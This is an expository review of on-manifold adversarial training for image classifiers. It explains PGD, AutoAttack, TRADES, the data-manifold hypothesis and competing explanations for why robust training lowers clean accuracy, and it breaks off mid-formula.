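# On-manifold adversarial training and clean accuracy in image classifiers

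## Adversarial training, clean accuracy and the data manifold

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to resist small changes to a picture that are chosen to fool it. For each training picture, an algorithm searches for the small change that most increases the classifier's error, and the classifier then learns from the altered picture with its correct label. This makes classifiers much harder to fool, but it also tends to make them less accurate on unaltered pictures.

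One proposed remedy, on-manifold adversarial training, looks for damaging changes only within the data manifold, the thin, curved region that natural images seem to occupy in the space of all possible images. Researchers hope the classifier will benefit from hard examples without having to fit images that never occur.

### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function $f_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, that takes an image $x$ and returns one score per label. It predicts the label with the highest score. Many experiments in this area use CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers, or one point in a 3,072-dimensional space.

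The loss measures how wrong the classifier's scores are, and is usually cross-entropy. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ that sum to one, and the loss is $L=-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when the correct label has a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it has a probability of 0.1. Standard training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average loss over the training images. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images, none of them used in training, that the classifier labels correctly.

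*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses the common definition of an adversarial example. If a classifier labels an image $x$ correctly, then $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if the classifier gives it a different label, its pixel values are all legal, and the perturbation $\delta$ has size at most a fixed radius $\varepsilon$. The norm ball is the set of all perturbations within that limit, and its shape depends on the norm used to measure size. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line length, while the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single colour value.

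A typical limit is $\varepsilon=8/255$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The limit is a fraction because image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1. A red value of 120 may change to anything from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range. All 3,072 values may shift at once, each independently, and people generally cannot see the difference. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack with a stated size limit.

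### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches the norm ball for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on the attacked images. This is ordinary adversarial training, in which a perturbation may point in any direction in pixel space and is not constrained by what real images look like.

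Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t),y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising each colour value would raise or lower the loss. PGD keeps only the sign and moves every value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then brings back any value that has left the norm ball around the *original* image or the valid range of pixel values. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 on the 0–255 scale, with $\varepsilon=8$ and a random starting point inside the ball. Suppose a colour value is 120 in the original and 125 at the random start. If the gradient is positive, the first step moves it to 127. A second positive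 gradient would move it to 129, outside the permitted range of 112 to 128, so the projection sets it to 128. After the last step, the training algorithm updates $\theta$ as usual, using the attacked image with the original label.

PGD is also used to test a trained classifier, by attacking the test images and counting how many are still classified correctly. This count gives only an upper bound on the true robustness, since a better attack might succeed where PGD fails. Croce and Hein identify two weaknesses in plain PGD. Its step size is fixed, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can shrink to zero when the classifier is extremely confident, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow.

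Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings to tune:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, applied to the cross-entropy loss;
- the same version applied to a loss that does not change when all the scores grow in proportion, and which aims at one wrong label after another;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label;
- Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and needs no gradients.

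AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 classifiers. AutoAttack is still the usual benchmark, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable. Robust accuracy measured with PGD alone is somewhat suspect, especially when the defence is new.

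One variant of adversarial training matters for everything that follows, because it has a dial for the trade-off. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's robust error into two parts. Some images it gets wrong anyway. Others it gets right, but they lie so close to the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes, that a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can carry them across. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each part:

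$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the classifier's list of label probabilities for $x$, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one such list is from another. The loss on the clean image rewards correct answers. The KL term penalises any change of answer inside the norm ball, and it does so without using the label at all. The weight $\beta$ sets how much steadiness counts against correctness. (Zhang and colleagues call the weight $1/\lambda$; the notation with $\beta$ and KL appears in later work such as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020).)

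Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network of a common design, and tested with 20 steps of PGD:

| Weight $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Increasing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by about 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4. Increasing it from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by only 6 more points and lowered clean accuracy by another 5. A method that raises clean accuracy but loses some robustness may therefore achieve nothing that a smaller $\beta$ would not.

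### The cost in clean accuracy

In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) compared two ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. The model with standard training reached 91.80% accuracy on clean images and 5.39% under a PGD attack. The model with ordinary adversarial training, at $\varepsilon=8/255$ and ten PGD steps, reached 80.72% on clean images and 50.18% under PGD. Adversarial training made the classifier much more robust to the attack but more than doubled its error rate on clean images, from about 8% to about 19%.

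Adversarial training does not always lower clean accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that it can raise clean accuracy when training images are scarce, most clearly on MNIST's handwritten digits, but that the benefit turns into a loss as the training set grows. Larger networks and better training recipes have not removed this loss. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust CIFAR-10 classifiers for the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 have clean accuracies from 82% to 94%, and they are still substantially less accurate than standard classifiers of the same architecture. The one exception in that benchmark is CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, where some robust models match or beat the standard reference on clean images.

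### The data manifold

An image made of 3,072 random colour values looks like static, and repeated draws are very unlikely to produce a recognisable picture of a frog or anything else. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) describes the manifold hypothesis as the claim that image data lies on unknown low-dimensional submanifolds of pixel space. A manifold is a set that may curve overall but looks flat up close. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move without leaving the set. The surface of a globe, for example, is a manifold of intrinsic dimension two in three-dimensional space.

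For some artificial images, the manifold is known exactly. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, use dSprites, a collection of 64 × 64 greyscale pictures that each show a square, an ellipse or a heart. The scale, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position of a given shape determine the whole picture, so the pictures of hearts form a four-dimensional surface in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

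Photographs have no such list of quantities, and the hypothesis is harder to establish for them. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, call it controversial and repeat two arguments for it from a textbook by Goodfellow and others. The first is that every natural image has close neighbours that are also natural images, such as versions with slightly different contrast or brightness. The second is that random pixels almost never make a meaningful picture.

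Pope and colleagues also estimated the dimension from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. In a $d$-dimensional set, the number of neighbours within radius $r$ grows like $r^d$, so $d$ can be estimated from the rate of growth. They got 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At the size they used, each ImageNet photograph has 150,528 colour values.

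Those numbers are probably too low. A diffusion model learns to generate images by removing noise, and when the noise is slight, its corrections point almost straight back towards the manifold. *Your Diffusion Model Secretly Knows the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2022) uses this to count the directions that lead off the manifold, then subtracts that count from the total number of dimensions to get the manifold's dimension. For MNIST, Pope and colleagues got 7 to 13 with the neighbour method. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) quotes diffusion-based estimates of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, roughly ten times as high. Even 152 is less than a fifth of an MNIST image's 784 pixels, so the manifold is still low-dimensional, but its dimension evidently differs between kinds of image and no single figure is settled.

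In practice, researchers approximate the true manifold with a generative model. The model's decoder, $\mathrm{dec}$, turns a short vector $z$, called the latent code, into an image. Many such models also have an encoder, $\mathrm{enc}$, that maps an image back to a code. As $z$ varies, the decoder's outputs form a surface in pixel space, which serves as the approximation. If the code is shorter than the manifold's true intrinsic dimension, the surface must leave out some of the ways in which real images vary.

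### Perturbations along the manifold and away from it

The manifold is nearly flat close to any given image. The tangent space at that image is the flat space that touches the manifold there, and small steps along it stay on the manifold to a first approximation. Normal directions are perpendicular to the tangent space and lead off the manifold. Any perturbation $\delta$ is the sum of a tangential component and a normal component.

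For example, suppose the manifold near some point is the $x$–$y$ plane, and take $\delta=(0.03,\,0.03,\,0.03)$. Its tangential component is $(0.03,\,0.03,\,0)$, with length $\sqrt{0.03^2+0.03^2}\approx0.042$, and its normal component is $(0,\,0,\,0.03)$, with length 0.03. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of $\delta$ is 0.03, just inside the limit of 8/255. The norm ball limits all three coordinates equally, even though only the third moves the point off the manifold.

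For images, one has to estimate the tangent space. Yi, Lai and Li (2026), in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, estimate it with a decoder. They vary each entry of the latent code slightly and record the main direction in which the decoded image changes. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $A$, the tangential component of $\delta$ is $A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top\delta$, and the normal component is the remainder. In the example above, the columns of $A$ would be $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and the formula sets the third coordinate of $\delta$ to zero.

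In pixel space the normal directions are by far the more numerous. If CIFAR-10 had an intrinsic dimension of 26, the upper estimate from Pope and colleagues, each image would have 26 tangential directions and 3,046 normal ones. A perturbation in a random direction would then have a tangential component only about 9% as long as the whole. (Adversarial perturbations are not random, so this is a baseline and not a prediction.)

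A tangential perturbation is also only an approximation of a move along the manifold. On a sphere of radius 1, a straight tangential step of length 0.042 ends about 0.0009 above the surface. This gap grows with the square of the step length, so the approximation is accurate only for small steps. Changing the latent code avoids the problem because the decoder's output always lies on the model's surface.

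### On-manifold adversarial examples

Staying on the manifold is not enough to make a perturbed image a fair test. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, define an on-manifold adversarial example for an image $x$ with label $y$ as a perturbed version $\tilde{x}$ such that

$$f(\tilde{x})\neq y\quad\text{but}\quad p(y\mid\tilde{x})>p(y'\mid\tilde{x})\ \text{ for every other label }y'.$$

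Here $p$ is the true distribution of images and labels. The classifier must misclassify $\tilde{x}$ while the original label remains the most probable under $p$.

The requirement that a perturbation preserve the true label hardly needs stating for a small norm ball, since a shift of eight levels per colour value will not turn a frog into a truck. Moving along the manifold can change the label, because the path may lead from one real image to a quite different one. Stutz and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 5 that changes until it is more likely to be a 6. A classifier that answers "6" is then correct, and training it to answer "5" would teach it an error about images that really occur, which would reduce clean accuracy.

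Because $p$ is unknown, Stutz and colleagues enforce the condition indirectly. They fit a separate generative model to each class, so a search that starts from a 5 covers only images that the model for 5s can generate. They also limit the change to each entry of the latent code to at most $\eta$, the latent radius. How well this enforces the condition depends on how well the generative models fit their classes.

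The proposal, then, is to keep the min-max objective and change the set that the inner maximisation searches. For each training image $x_n$ with latent code $z_n=\mathrm{enc}(x_n)$, on-manifold adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta\sum_n\max_{\|\zeta\|\le\eta}L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{dec}(z_n+\zeta)),\,y_n\big),$$

where $\zeta$ is a perturbation of the latent code. If the generative model is accurate, every image the attack finds is one that could have turned up in the test set, with a label that is still right, so learning to classify it should help clean accuracy and not hurt it. The search never visits images off the manifold, though, and an attacker who can alter pixels freely is under no obligation to stay on it. For that reason some researchers use combined training, which adds norm-ball adversarial examples to the on-manifold ones and tries to recover clean accuracy without giving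 up resistance to pixel-space attacks.

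## Why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy

On-manifold adversarial training can win back clean accuracy only if perturbations that leave the data manifold are what lowers it. Researchers have offered three main explanations:

- **Noise.** An adversarially trained classifier has to learn patterns that no real image contains, and learns the real images less well as a result.
- **Fragile features.** Small perturbations can erase real clues to an image's label, so a robust classifier has to do without those clues.
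- **Insensitivity.** Robustness off the manifold costs nothing, and accuracy falls only when the classifier also stops responding to changes along the manifold.

Constraining perturbations to the manifold makes good sense under the noise explanation and much less under the other two.

### Attacks leave the manifold

Stutz and colleagues tested where ordinary adversarial examples lie relative to the data manifold, using FONTS, a data set whose manifold they knew. It consists of 28 × 28 images of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, with each image randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. The program that draws the images acts as a perfect decoder. It takes a letter, a typeface and six transformation parameters and returns the corresponding image.

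Stutz et al. (2019) trained a classifier on images of letters drawn by a program, then attacked it with perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each successful adversarial example $\tilde{x}$, they kept the letter and typeface fixed and searched for the nearest picture $\pi(\tilde{x})$ that the program could draw. The distance $\|\tilde{x}-\pi(\tilde{x})\|_2$ measures how far the example lies from the manifold. The nearest picture was almost always the original test image, so this distance was about equal to the length of the whole perturbation. This means that the perturbations left the manifold almost at right angles. If a perturbation had run partly along the manifold, the nearest picture would have been a different one, such as a slightly rotated copy of the letter.

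EMNIST, a larger MNIST-style collection of handwritten characters, has no known decoder, so Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold around each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours. They got the same result.

The right angle between adversarial perturbations and the manifold is weak evidence that ordinary attacks are especially likely to follow normal directions, because these directions are so numerous that even a random perturbation runs almost entirely along them. With the six tangential directions of FONTS among 784 pixels, a random perturbation's distance from the manifold is 99.6% of its length, and with the 50 directions used on EMNIST it is about 97%. The measurement does establish that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, and the noise explanation requires only that.

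Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, showed the preference clearly by inserting rows and columns of constant-valued pixels into CIFAR-10 images. These pixels never vary in the data, so changing one always moves the image off the manifold. With standard training, a ResNet-18 reached 95.63% clean accuracy on the enlarged images, against 90.47% on the originals, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell to zero. Resetting the inserted pixels of the attacked images to their constants brought accuracy back to 86.25%, so nearly all the damage came from changes to those pixels.

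That 86.25% is not a robust accuracy, because an attacker who knew about the reset could perturb the original pixels instead. The network trained on ordinary images was just as easy to fool, with a robust accuracy of 0.01%. The experiment shows that standard training can leave a classifier very sensitive in directions where the data never vary, but it does not measure how much clean accuracy is lost by removing that sensitivity.

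### The price in training data

According to Stutz and colleagues, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because the network has to learn seemingly random noise patterns as well as the task itself. This harder learning problem should require more examples. They trained a 13-layer residual network on FONTS with training sets of different sizes and found that adversarial training needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of normal training.

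If this holds generally, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy at a given training set size but does not limit the accuracy a classifier can reach with more data. Learning curves flatten as the training set grows, so the accuracy gap should shrink even if adversarial training needs twice the data. On CIFAR-10, however, Tsipras and colleagues found that the gap opened up as the training set grew to its full size. The two results are compatible if 50,000 photographs are too few to reach the flat part of the curve, but the CIFAR-10 result does not directly support the noise explanation.

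Stutz and colleagues also varied the amount of data under normal training. More data lowered the error on clean images but left the success rate of attacks almost unchanged. This counts against the idea that a classifier becomes more fragile simply by becoming more accurate. But it is only weak evidence about adversarial training, the one method for which test error and attack success changed together.

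Two further arguments motivate methods that select training examples by their tangential component. One uses total variation, and the other uses a toy problem about excessive margins.

### When low-dimensional data removes the trade-off

More data can help only if some classifier is both accurate and robust. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, proved that one exists for a simple kind of low-dimensional data. Each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, a latent vector $z$ of $k$ numbers, and an image $x$ of $d$ pixels:

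$$x=\varphi(Wz),\qquad z\sim N(y\mu,\,I_k).$$

The latent vector comes from a Gaussian centred at $\mu$ for one class and at $-\mu$ for the other. The $d\times k$ matrix $W$ maps the vector's $k$ entries to $d$ pixel values, and $\varphi$ is an increasing function, with slope at least $c>0$, that acts on each pixel separately. All images therefore lie on a $k$-dimensional surface.

The Bayes-optimal classifier always gives the label that is more probable for the image it sees, so no classifier has higher clean accuracy. Javanmard and Mehrabi studied its boundary risk, which is the probability that it labels an image correctly but some perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ changes its answer. For attacks in an $\ell_p$ norm with $p\ge2$, they proved that the boundary risk tends to zero as $d$ grows, provided that

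$$\frac{\varepsilon\,d^{\,1/2-1/p}}{\sigma_{\min}(W)}\to 0.$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(W)$, the smallest singular value of $W$, is the least factor by which $W$ stretches a latent vector. When it is large, an attacker must change the image a lot to imitate even a small change in $z$. For $\ell_2$ attacks, the proof bounds the boundary risk by $\varepsilon/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,c\,\sigma_{\min}(W))$.

Suppose $\varphi$ is the identity, every pixel has variance 1 within each class, and $W$ stretches all latent vectors equally. Then $\sigma_{\min}(W)=\sqrt{d/k}$. With 300 pixels, 3 latent dimensions and $\varepsilon=1$, $\sigma_{\min}(W)=10$ and the boundary risk is at most about 0.04, so the most accurate classifier is also close to the most robust. With 300 latent dimensions the bound is 0.40, which guarantees very little.

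The result is much weaker for the $\ell_\infty$ attacks common in image experiments. In the same example, the condition becomes $\varepsilon\sqrt{k}\to0$. The number of pixels $d$ cancels out because changing every pixel by $\varepsilon$ gives a perturbation of length $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, which grows as fast as the stretch does. With a fixed limit such as 8/255, adding pixels therefore does not help meet the condition.

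Javanmard and Mehrabi also proved that a classifier that uses only the first pixel has a boundary risk above some constant, whatever $d$ and $k$ are, so low-dimensional data makes robustness possible but does not guarantee it. They showed that ordinary adversarial training of a linear classifier drives the boundary risk to zero under the same condition on $W$, although the training makes no use of the manifold. The trade-off is therefore not inevitable, which is encouraging for on-manifold training, but in this model the standard method already overcomes it.

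They also tested the idea on digits. They fitted mixtures of low-rank Gaussians to MNIST's zeros and sixes and generated new images from them, which let them compute the Bayes-optimal classifier exactly. For one sample image at each latent dimension, the $\ell_2$ perturbation that fooled this classifier had size 22.6 for dimension 1, 11 for dimension 10 and 7 for dimension 100. These perturbations were probably larger than necessary, because the attack used the gradients of a separate neural network instead of attacking the classifier directly.

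### How adversarial training reshapes a Gaussian classifier

Xiao and colleagues used another Gaussian model to analyze how adversarial training changes a classifier. The two labels are equally likely, and images with label $y$ come from $N(y\mu,\Sigma)$. The classifier estimates the mean and covariance and labels an image by the sign of $\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood, so an attacker tries to lower the image's likelihood under these estimates.

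The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are the directions in which the data vary independently, and each eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance in one direction. Directions along the manifold have positive variance, and directions off it have none. If the classifier estimates the variance in one direction as $s$, a point at distance $u$ from the mean in that direction adds $u^2/2s$ to the loss, so the same displacement raises the loss more where $s$ is small. Xiao and colleagues find that an unconstrained attack raises the loss without limit when some true variances are zero and the classifier has estimated them correctly. The attack is concentrated in the off-manifold directions.

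Adversarial training responds by widening the estimated Gaussian. To calculate by how much, Xiao and colleagues solve a modified problem, in which the limit applies to the average perturbation and not to each image. A penalty $L\delta^2/2$ represents the limit, and a larger $L$ means a weaker attack. In a single direction, the attacker chooses $\delta$ to maximise

$$\frac{(u+\delta)^2}{2s}-\frac{L\delta^2}{2},$$

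which moves the point from $u$ to $u\,Ls/(Ls-1)$. The trained classifier has to match the variance of these shifted points, so $s=\lambda\,\big(Ls/(Ls-1)\big)^2$. Solving for the ratio of the trained variance to the true one gives their formula:

$$\frac{s}{\lambda}=\frac12+\frac{1}{L\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{L\lambda}+\frac14}.$$

For a wide direction with $L\lambda=10$, the ratio is $0.5+0.1+\sqrt{0.35}\approx1.19$. For a thin direction with $L\lambda=0.1$, it is $0.5+10+\sqrt{10.25}\approx13.7$. Training therefore makes the wide direction look only slightly more variable than it is, but makes the thin one look almost fourteen times as variable.

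The effect on clean accuracy depends on whether the classes differ in the thin direction. The classifier's weight on a direction is its mean divided by its estimated variance, so widening a direction reduces its influence. Suppose $L=1$ and two directions have variances 10 and 0.1, with the class means one standard deviation either side of zero in each. The two directions are then equally informative. The classifier has a clean accuracy of 92.1% with the true variances and 86.1% with the widened ones, little better than the 84.1% it would get by ignoring the thin direction. If the classes do not differ in the thin direction, clean accuracy is 84.1% both before and after widening.

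In this model, thin directions lower clean accuracy under adversarial training only when they carry information about the label. With unlimited data, pure off-manifold noise does not lower it. The noise explanation must therefore depend on something the model leaves out, such as a limited training set or a network that cannot treat each direction separately. The sample-size result on FONTS is consistent with an effect of limited training data.

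To look for the same pattern in real images, Xiao and colleagues attacked MNIST and CIFAR-10 images using trained networks and recomputed the variances. Attacks on networks with ordinary adversarial training increased the smallest variances and left the largest almost unchanged. Attacks through a generative model, on networks trained against such attacks, increased the largest. This agrees with the theory, though not very decisively, because noise spread evenly over all directions would also show up mainly in the smallest variances.

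### Accuracy that depends on fragile features

The fragile-feature explanation starts from thin but informative directions like the one in the example. Tsipras and colleagues constructed data in which accuracy depends on such directions. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ (say 0.95) and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, each drawn from $N(\eta y,1)$ with a very small $\eta$.

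A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all $d$ weak features has mean $\eta y$ and variance $1/d$. If $\eta=3/\sqrt d$, the sign of the average gives the correct label more than 99% of the time. With 10,000 weak features, $\eta$ is only 0.03. An attacker who may change every feature by $2\eta=0.06$ can move the mean of each weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, which makes the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class. The strong feature, which is $+1$ or $-1$, hardly changes.

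Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$ against this attack. For $p=0.95$ the bound is $19\delta$. The factor of 19 comes from inputs whose strong and weak features disagree, such as those whose strong feature points to $+1$ and whose weak features point to $-1$. These inputs make up 5% of clean examples with label $-1$, so an accurate classifier has to answer $-1$ on them. They also make up 95% of attacked examples with label $+1$, where that answer is wrong. Answering $-1$ on them therefore produces 19 times as many errors under attack as correct answers on clean data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both.

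More data does not help, because the bound applies to every classifier, including the Bayes-optimal one. The bound does not contradict Javanmard and Mehrabi's theorem, which requires $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ to approach zero. Here the weak features vary independently in every direction, so the data have no low-dimensional manifold, and $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ stays at 6 however large $d$ becomes.

Stutz and colleagues object that the attack changes the true label. After the shift, the weak features favour $-y$ by odds of about $e^{18}$ to 1 in a typical case, while the strong feature favours $y$ by only 19 to 1. Under the true distribution, the attacked input almost certainly belongs to the other class, so it is not an on-manifold adversarial example, which by definition must keep its most probable label. Adversarial training therefore penalises the classifier for correctly predicting $-y$.

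The objection is correct, but it does not rule out the explanation. In practice, adversarial training keeps the original label for every perturbed image, and people see no change of class in the photograph. If real photographs contain informative clues that a perturbation of at most 8/255 can reverse, ordinary adversarial training will suppress those clues and clean accuracy will fall. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that classifiers may outscore people on some benchmarks because they use brittle clues that people ignore. They also found that, for linear classifiers on MNIST, adding pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

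*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still lists predictive but non-robust features among the main explanations of the trade-off, and credits this account to Ilyas and others. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites a different proposal, by Nakkiran, that accuracy falls because the available classifiers are too simple to be both accurate and robust. If so, larger networks should close the gap, but so far they have not.

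### When robustness off the manifold is free

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the noise explanation. They start with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which is undefined off the manifold because neither class has images there. To define it everywhere, they add slight noise to the data distribution, which gives every point some probability. They then prove that this classifier's gradient lies along the manifold, and more precisely along the part of the image that is relevant to the label, such as the animal and not the background. Because the gradient has no component normal to the manifold, small perturbations in that direction barely change the output. The most accurate classifier possible is therefore already robust to small off-manifold perturbations.

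Their second argument concerns training. One way to make a classifier robust is to penalise the size of its gradient. Because the tangential and normal parts of the gradient are at right angles, the objective splits into

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\|\nabla^{\mathrm{on}}f(x)\|^2\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla^{\mathrm{off}}f(x)\|^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is now the weight of the penalty. All the training images lie on the manifold, so the loss $\ell$ depends only on what the classifier does there. The normal part of the gradient can shrink to zero without raising the loss. The tangential part cannot, because the classifier has to change its answer somewhere between a frog and a truck. The argument assumes that a network can adjust its behaviour on and off the manifold independently, and Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for real networks.

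To test the idea, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods, including $\ell_2$ adversarial training, at many strengths. They estimated the tangent space with an autoencoder, split random noise into its tangential and normal components, and measured how much each component changed the network's output probabilities. As robust training became stronger, the response to normal noise fell, while the response to tangential noise at first stayed roughly constant. The tangential response fell only at higher strengths, and clean accuracy then dropped steeply. All three methods they plotted showed this pattern.

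This is the best direct evidence for the insensitivity explanation, but it is a correlation. A network that gives nearly the same probabilities to every image will be both insensitive and inaccurate, so the two declines may come from the same failure, without one causing the other. The noise was also random, and a network can withstand random noise in a direction where an adversarial perturbation would still fool it.

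Even if the explanation is right, on-manifold adversarial training does not necessarily require the kind of robustness that lowers accuracy. It requires the correct label throughout a region where the true label does not change, and a classifier can meet this requirement and still change its prediction sharply at the true class boundary. This holds only if the latent radius $\eta$ is small enough to keep the region on one side of that boundary.

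### Training on normal perturbations only

If robustness off the manifold is free, one could train on normal perturbations alone, the opposite of on-manifold training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, a different group from the one behind TRADES, arrive at this suggestion by splitting adversarial risk into parts. The normal risk $R_{\mathrm{nor}}$ is the probability that a perturbation at right angles to the manifold causes an error. The in-manifold risk $R_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the probability that another point on the manifold, within the size limit, receives the wrong label. For a smooth manifold and a small enough $\varepsilon$, they prove that

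$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon)\le R_{\mathrm{std}}+R_{\mathrm{nor}}(\varepsilon)+R_{\mathrm{in}}(2\varepsilon)+\mathrm{NNR}(\varepsilon),$$

where $R_{\mathrm{std}}$ is the error rate on clean data. The limit doubles to $2\varepsilon$ because an attacked point lies within $\varepsilon$ of the original, and the nearest point on the manifold lies within another $\varepsilon$ of that. The last term, the nearby-normal risk, covers points that are safe from normal and in-manifold perturbations but have a neighbour that is open to a normal one.

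Their example shows that this extra term can matter a great deal. The data lie on a line segment of length 1 in a plane, all with the same label. The decision boundary stays far from the segment except at $n$ short, evenly spaced stretches, where it comes within $\varepsilon/2$. These stretches have a total length of $1/n$, so with $n=100$ the normal risk is 1%. But with $\varepsilon=0.1$, every point on the segment can reach the boundary at one of these stretches by moving a little along the segment and a little away from it. The clean and in-manifold risks are both zero, but the adversarial risk is 100%.

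If the normal risk is exactly zero, the extra term disappears and $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\varepsilon)\le R_{\mathrm{std}}+R_{\mathrm{in}}(2\varepsilon)$. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that training on normal perturbations alone might improve robustness while avoiding the trade-off with clean accuracy, but they leave an algorithm for real images to future work.

Their own experiments give it little support. They trained small networks on points from a circle and from a flat square in three-dimensional space. These are the adversarial risks on the square when a single curve separates the classes:

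| Perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ | Standard training | Ordinary adversarial training | Normal perturbations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.114 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| 0.5 | 0.247 | 0.186 | 0.250 |
| 0.8 | 0.233 | 0.167 | 0.234 |

Training on normal perturbations did about as well as standard training, and ordinary adversarial training did better. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the classifier trained on normal perturbations had a normal risk of 0.004 and an in-manifold risk of 0.252, which accounts for essentially all of its adversarial risk.

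Much of that in-manifold risk is unavoidable for an accurate classifier. The points fill the square up to the curve between the classes, and roughly a quarter of them are close enough for a perturbation of 0.5 to move them across it. A classifier with no clean errors would therefore have an adversarial risk of about 0.25. To lower that risk, a classifier has to move its boundary away from the true one, for example by straightening the curve, which misclassifies some clean points. In this toy problem the trade-off comes from perturbations along the manifold, as in the insensitivity explanation, and also from perturbations that change the true label, as Stutz and colleagues say of Tsipras's example.

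### The dimension of class regions

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of the off-manifold space adversarial training brings under control. They looked at all the inputs to which a network assigns a given class with a probability above 0.9, and sampled this class region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passed the threshold.

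They measured the dimension of each region mainly with the participation ratio,

$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

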